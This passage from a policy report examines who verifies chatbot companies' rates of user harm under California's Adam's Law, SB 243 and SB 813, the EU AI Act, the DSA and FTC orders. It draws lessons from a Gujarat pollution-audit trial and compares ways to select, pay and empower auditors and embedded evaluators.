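- have no financial, business or employment tie that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, apart from reasonable pay for the audit;
- not audit systems or controls that they designed or operated;
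- not assign staff who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months;
- not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.

Licensed accountants satisfy these rules if they follow their own profession's standards. An earlier draft had stricter limits on employment, barring auditors from working for the company for 12 months after an audit.

AB 1405 also requires the auditor's report to list gaps in the evidence and access the auditor received. If a company refused to show the auditor any conversations, the report should list that refusal. The public might not learn of it, because Adam's Law does not require companies to include these gaps in their summaries.

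AB 1405's independence rules bind only registered auditors, so they might not cover the first audits of existing chatbots. Those audits are due by 1 January 2029, the same day registration becomes compulsory. An auditor who finished in November 2028 would meet the deadline without having to register. For that first round, the only independence requirement might be the phrase "independent third-party auditor" in Adam's Law, which does not define it. The state could open the register early, but auditors would not have to join it before 2029.

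### SB 243 and the count of crisis referrals

California already had a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in force since January 2026. It requires companies to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. These requirements cover adults as well as children, unlike the duties in Adam's Law.

From 1 July 2027, companies must report once a year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. They must describe their protocols and give the number of crisis referrals their chatbot issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover referrals from 2026. Adam's Law leaves this duty in place, because it changes only the section of SB 243 that contained the rules for minors and keeps the referral requirement.

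The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It can rise because more users are in distress, because the chatbot has more users, or because the chatbot has become better at offering help. Suppose users express suicidal thoughts 200,000 times in a year. A chatbot that gives a crisis number half the time will make 100,000 referrals. If it improves to three-quarters, the count will rise to 150,000, although nobody has become more distressed. A drop in hotline referrals like the one Common Sense Media found in ChatGPT would lower the count and make it look better, even though the chatbot was offering help less often.

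Readers will not be able to calculate a rate from the count of referrals in the report alone. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) shows that the report may contain only the items on the law's list, which includes neither the number of users nor the number of people who received a referral. Someone who saw the hotline message 30 times therefore counts as 30 referrals. The law requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but does not require them to report what they measure.

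Nobody has to check the count that California will publish under SB 243. Adam's Law requires an audit only of compliance with its own chapter of the state code, and SB 243 is in a different chapter. The policies that auditors examine under Adam's Law do not have to produce a number.

A March 2025 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) came closer to combining monitoring with outside audits. It would have made companies report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject. It would also have required regular third-party audits of compliance with the whole law, which would have given auditors a reason to check those counts.

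Legislators amended the bill on 4 September 2025 to replace the audits with self-reporting. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, then withdrew its support and warned that the weakened bill could give parents a false sense of protection.

### Voluntary verification under SB 813

A third California law from September 2026, SB 813, lets the state officially recognise "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria. Applicants must explain which metrics and methods they plan to use. Recognised organisations must report each year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding.

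SB 813 could suit an audit of harm rates better than Adam's Law does, because the verification organisation proposes how to measure risk. For example, it could offer to relabel a random sample of users' conversations. But the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework.

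Lawsuits may give companies one reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. A company facing many lawsuits might find such an audit worth paying for. It might also prefer an audit of its procedures to one that could produce a higher estimate of the number of users at risk.

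An earlier draft would have created a state commission to write the standards. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the standards would have included minimum standards based on existing law and "advanced" standards for systems that went well beyond it. The enacted version has neither the commission nor the advanced standards, which might have covered measuring harm.

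### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that imposes a general duty to keep monitoring systems after release, but it falls on providers of "high-risk" systems. They must collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life. They must also report serious incidents to national authorities, including any that lead directly or indirectly to a death or to serious harm to someone's health. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died.

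The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the act's high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A general consumer chatbot normally falls into neither group, so most of the conversations counted in OpenAI's rates would remain outside these rules even then.

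Separate duties apply to the most powerful general-purpose models, which probably include those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since August 2025, their providers have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and in some cases calls for independent outside evaluators. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Suicide and emotional dependence are not among them, although manipulation could overlap with both.

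Incident reporting also depends on what the provider knows. The provider of a high-risk system must report when it finds a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can seldom establish either from chat logs alone. Even if providers reported every incident, the authorities would have individual cases rather than a rate, and the act does not require the authorities to publish the reports.

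### Federal orders and the White House accord

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children and teenagers who use chatbots as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Among other things, the FTC asked how the companies measure, test and monitor negative effects before and after a chatbot's release.

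These orders required the companies to disclose more about their own measurements than the California laws do. But they were a one-time request, with no outside auditor and no continuing duty to monitor. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It may publish its findings, but that can take years. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024.

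The newest federal commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and which no court can enforce. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An internal control is a procedure, such as a required sign-off before a release. An auditor could find that a company's controls work without estimating how many users show signs of psychosis.

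### Whether anyone must verify a harm rate

None of these instruments obliges an outsider to verify how often users come to harm, or even how often they show signs of it.

| Instrument | What the company must produce | What an outsider must check |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law | Risk assessments and safety policies | Whether the company adopted the required policies and followed them |
| SB 243 | A yearly count of crisis referrals | Nothing |
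| SB 813 | Nothing | Nothing, unless the company volunteers |
| EU AI Act | Reports of individual serious incidents | No rate of harm |
| FTC orders of 2025 | One set of answers about its products and monitoring | Nothing |

One reason to begin with procedures is that an auditor can establish fairly quickly whether a company has a crisis protocol and uses it, while experts still disagree about which conversations show suicidal intent. Another is that a company that fails to follow its own protocol needs to fix that, however many conversations actually show suicidal intent. But a company can follow its protocol exactly and still miss most of the people it is meant to protect, and a compliance audit may not reveal this.

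Without writing a new law from scratch, California could add the number of users and the classifier's estimated error rates to the yearly report under SB 243, then have the Adam's Law audit cover that report. The auditor would need a right to sample conversations, including unflagged ones. Until then, outsiders can check a rate like OpenAI's 0.15% only if the company agrees.

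## Who should audit, and who should choose and pay them

A company that agrees to an audit usually picks the auditor too. Often it also pays the fee, sets the criteria and has a say in what is published. Each of these powers can weaken an audit on its own. Suppose an auditor could show that a chatbot company's classifier misses three in ten suicidal users. The company can hire a more lenient auditor next year, and an auditor that needs the fee may soften its wording. If the company sets the criteria, the auditor may never look for missed users, and if it controls publication, nobody outside the company may hear about them.

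California's AB 1405 restricts financial and employment ties between auditors and companies, but it still lets companies choose and pay their auditors. An experiment in India tested having someone else choose and pay the auditors.

### The Gujarat pollution trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The written rules were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports. But the factories chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the work.

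Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. They randomly placed about half the plants in a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the report said. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, probably less than a proper audit cost.
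- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, a step the researchers call "backchecks".
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the backchecks earned more, on a scale from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

Late in the second year, the researchers also backchecked plants in the old system. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particles in smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, but 59% were above it in the backchecks. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings.

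The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants assigned to them under the new system. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The difference was clear for water pollution but not for air, and most of it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The estimate is also sensitive to a few extreme readings at plants in the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

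Because the trial tested the four features as a package, it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the new system when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the other features would work alone. For example, paying auditors a flat fee from a central pool does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor.

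### How far the trial applies to chatbots

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other industries. But the finding about selection and payment seems likely to carry over, because it concerns auditors' incentives, not pollution. Gujarat's auditors were qualified, faced limits on repeat work and could lose their licences, yet many still reported what their clients wanted.

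Backchecks could be easier to run on chatbots, because a second team could relabel exactly the stored conversations the auditor sampled, whereas smoke from a chimney changes between visits. However, no instrument measures suicidal intent, and two careful clinicians may disagree about the same person. Paying auditors to match the second team could therefore teach them to guess its opinions. Bonuses would be safer if they depended only on cases where several clinicians agreed.

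Auditors in Gujarat reported false figures for compliance with a legal limit. With chatbots, the greater risk is an accurate figure based on a poor definition. Randomly assigning auditors would stop a company from choosing a lenient one, but an honest auditor could still apply a definition that left out most people in danger.

The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that imposed serious penalties. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten. No law limits the share of a chatbot's users who are suicidal, and such a law would be unfair, since a company doesn't control who confides in its chatbot. Accurate audits would be more likely to change a company's behaviour if penalties depended on things it does control, such as how many people its classifier misses or how often its chatbot gives dangerous replies.

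### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

Audits under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act show how auditors perform when online services choose them. The article requires the largest platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year and publish the report.

These audits will soon include ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply and must assess risks including effects on users' mental well-being. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) states that the audit duty applies to ChatGPT's search function, and that many questions will be settled only as the Commission supervises it. One such question is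 whether auditors will examine conversations in which ChatGPT never searches the web.

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*).

The main dispute is over the criteria auditors should use, because someone has to decide what the act's vague terms mean, such as "frequently" and "without undue delay". Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's criteria for Facebook consisted of the text of the law and, where one existed, Facebook's own definition. For handling complaints, Facebook took "without undue delay" to mean within 72 hours. Under its contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel objects that auditors who work this way check whether a company follows its own reading of the law, when their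 task is to check whether it follows the law.

Audit firms differ in how they read the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* notes that the final version removed any suggestion that auditors may replace management's criteria with their own. An auditor who dislikes the company's criteria can still add a comment to a positive conclusion. Under this reading, OpenAI could choose a narrow definition of harm to mental well-being, and its auditor could criticise the definition but would have to use it.

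The first audits also had large gaps where regulators were most worried. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the Commission was already investigating them and might hold evidence EY had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

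EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. An audit of ChatGPT with the same exclusion would cover neither the model nor the classifiers meant to detect people in distress.

X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave conclusions despite the Commission's investigation, and it was the only auditor to find a company in breach of its duties on systemic risk. In one case, X said it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but couldn't produce it. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation. The next year, X hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on anything under investigation.

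X may have had other reasons for the change, and some EU laws require companies to rotate their auditors. But Article 37 did not prevent X from replacing a critical auditor with one that had joined an industry group committed to saying less.

Nearly all of the 2024 audit reports contained at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Auditors criticised clients on other duties but held back on systemic risk, where no settled benchmarks exist. Harm to chatbot users also lacks settled benchmarks, so auditors would probably hold back there too if each company and its auditor were left to set them.

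### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to their own employees'. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

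Ten days later, Anthropic announced terms with METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

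METR, however, cannot access customer data. This protects users, and METR may not need their chats to study the risks it specialises in. But without them it could not relabel a random sample of conversations to check a published rate of harm.

Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. It says it will consider giving SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, more access after its current review. An evaluator hoping for more access has a reason not to upset the company.

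Anthropic also chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, and will pay Accenture directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, so it would not pay these evaluators but would still choose them.

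OpenAI's four assessors are METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz quotes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but may not redact evidence merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Under similar terms, an auditor who heard from a safety reviewer that managers had ignored a rising rate of dependence would need the company's confirmation or independent evidence, such as a document, to publish the claim.

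Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for violating its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account. An audit contract could reduce the uncertainty by giving auditors the right to interview staff privately and stating what employees may tell them.

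### Comparing the candidates

The table gives a rough assessment of each candidate for one job, auditing the rate at which a chatbot's users show signs of harm.

| Candidate | Independence from the company | Technical skill | Clinical knowledge | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Usually chosen and paid by the client | Strong on records and sampling, weaker on AI models | Would have to hire it | Large |
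| Specialist nonprofits | Often no fee, but they need continued access | Strong on AI models | Limited | Small |
| Commercial evaluators | May have other business with the company | Strong on AI models | Varies | Can grow with demand |
| Academic and clinical consortia | Good if the funding comes from elsewhere | Varies | Strong | Small and often slow |
| Advocacy groups | Good, but they have positions to defend | Strong on test accounts | Through outside experts | Small |
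| Government AI institutes | Free of company money, but open to political pressure | Strong in some countries | Limited | Moderate |
| Health and consumer regulators | Free of company money, but open to political pressure | Would need to recruit | Strong in health agencies | Shared with other industries |
| Embedded evaluators | Chosen by the company so far | Strong on AI models | Limited | Very small |

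Staff from any of the other groups could be embedded in the company. Embedding would suit a harm audit because users' chats would not have to leave the company.

Accounting firms know how to confirm that a set of records is complete and routinely handle confidential information, so they may be the best choice to audit the calculation itself. But their work for Meta and under Article 37 suggests that they would leave the labels and definitions to the company unless a law required otherwise.

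The nonprofits know AI models better but have few people. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. They estimated that the whole field of specialised safety evaluators probably had a few hundred people, who mostly test whether models deceive or help with weapons or cyberattacks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, said of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

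An audit of one harm rate is a much smaller job. In the earlier example, auditors had to label a week of conversations from 20,500 users. If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on every user, this would take about 6,800 hours, or a year of full-time work for four people. If a grading model narrowed the sample to 900 users, the reading would take 300 hours.

AVERI, whose staff led the proposal for assurance levels, is a think tank that develops standards and tools and plans a few pilot audits, according to its cofounder Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI (Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*). It does not aim to become a large auditing firm. Its funders include the philanthropic organisations Halcyon Futures and Coefficient Giving, the AI Underwriting Company, and several current and former employees of leading AI companies, none of them executives. No donor provides most of the money.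 Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies have offered AVERI free use of their models.

These ties seem acceptable for an organisation that proposes standards, but someone who signs an audit should meet stricter rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company and that audit firms avoid relying heavily on one client. In other fields, a client typically raises concern when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only the five or six largest AI companies could hardly keep every client below that level.

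Commercial evaluators could take on more work quickly, but they usually need clients. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a partnership with what was then the US AI Safety Institute to design tests that developers could have run on their models through Scale. Testing and sharing the results with the government were both voluntary, so a developer could keep a poor score private.

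Clinicians are best placed to judge whether a week of messages shows suicidal intent. The psychiatric researchers in Denmark and at Vanderbilt did similar work when reading patients' notes for signs that a chatbot had contributed to harm. Hospitals and universities also have established rules for confidential records. But a clinician who helped a company write its definitions should not later judge whether those definitions are suitable.

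Advocacy groups are good at finding failures through test accounts, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT's alerts, and auditors can use the results to decide what to examine. But these groups are a poor choice for reading private conversations, because a group that campaigns for a law or sues a company could use what it found in its campaign or lawsuit.

Government AI institutes can be large for this field. Brundage and colleagues report, for example, that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Health regulators understand side effects and consumer regulators understand misleading claims, but neither normally reviews the classifiers of a general-purpose chatbot.

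Few auditors other than regulators can legally require a company to share information. The FTC can order a company to answer questions, and Article 37 entitles auditors to all relevant data from the services it covers. Elsewhere, a private auditor sees conversations only if the company agrees. Even then, European law on health data may require a clearer legal basis than the company's permission.

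### Four ways to choose and pay

| Model | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets the criteria | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hires and discloses the terms | Company | Company | Company, unless a law does | Auditor, subject to the company's redactions |
| Licensed pool | Regulator, at random | Levy on companies | Regulator | Auditor, with the regulator settling disputes over redactions |
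| Public body | Nobody needs to | Taxpayers or a levy | Public body | Public body |
| Technical auditor and clinical panel | Depends on the arrangement | Depends on the arrangement | Clinical panel | Both, in one report |

A company can choose an auditor for its skills and hire it without waiting for a new law. If the company publishes the contract, the fee and any limits on access, readers can take them into account when they judge the audit. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of disclosure may improve audits. What happened in Gujarat and at X counts against this model. A contract that ran for several years, and required a public explanation if the company ended it early, would make it harder for the company to drop a critical auditor.

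Randomly assigning auditors from a licensed pool has the best experimental support. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit would cost $1 million or more. A levy of a tenth of a cent per weekly user would cover one such audit of ChatGPT, so money need not be an obstacle. The main objection is that too few organisations are qualified. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while a chatbot regulator might start with four. But even if one of the four were lenient, a company would get it only about a quarter of the time under random assignment, whereas a company free to choose could hire it every year.

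Assigned auditors might also do as little as possible, since good work would not win them clients. Backchecks would help. Companies would also worry about trade secrets, because an auditor assigned to OpenAI one year could be assigned to Anthropic the next. Reuters reports that negotiators have discussed barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once, which would further shrink the small pool of available evaluators.

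Insurers, rather than a regulator, could pay for audits. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate audits. But an insurer cares most about harm that leads to claims, and someone who slowly withdraws from friends because of a chatbot may never file one. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but so little evidence exists that they don't recommend a specific model.

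A public body with its own legal access would not need to please a client. It could apply one definition to every company and return without warning. The strongest objection is that government staff would be reading people's most private conversations. A body like a national statistics office could limit this danger by working in a secure environment, keeping only counts, and being legally barred from passing anyone's chats to police. Users would still have to trust that a later government would keep those limits. A government hostile to AI regulation could also leave the body without money or staff.

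The fourth model divides the work between a technical auditor and a clinical panel. The auditor confirms that the logs are complete, draws the sample and calculates the rate. The panel writes the definition and labels the conversations without knowing how the classifier labelled them. It could include people who have experienced psychosis or suicidal thoughts, since they may recognise signs that clinicians miss. This arrangement would include a check of the labels, on which EY gave no opinion when it checked Meta's arithmetic.

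Dividing the work makes an audit slower, and each side may assume that the other has checked something. If the panel members disagree, the report should give a range of rates instead of a single number. More importantly, a company that chose and paid both groups could still pick people likely to favor it. The split would therefore work best if a regulator assigned the technical auditor and a separate health body appointed the panel. Until there are enough auditors to assign them at random, a company could hire the technical auditor on a fixed, published contract and let the health body appoint the panel, so that at least the company would not define harm.
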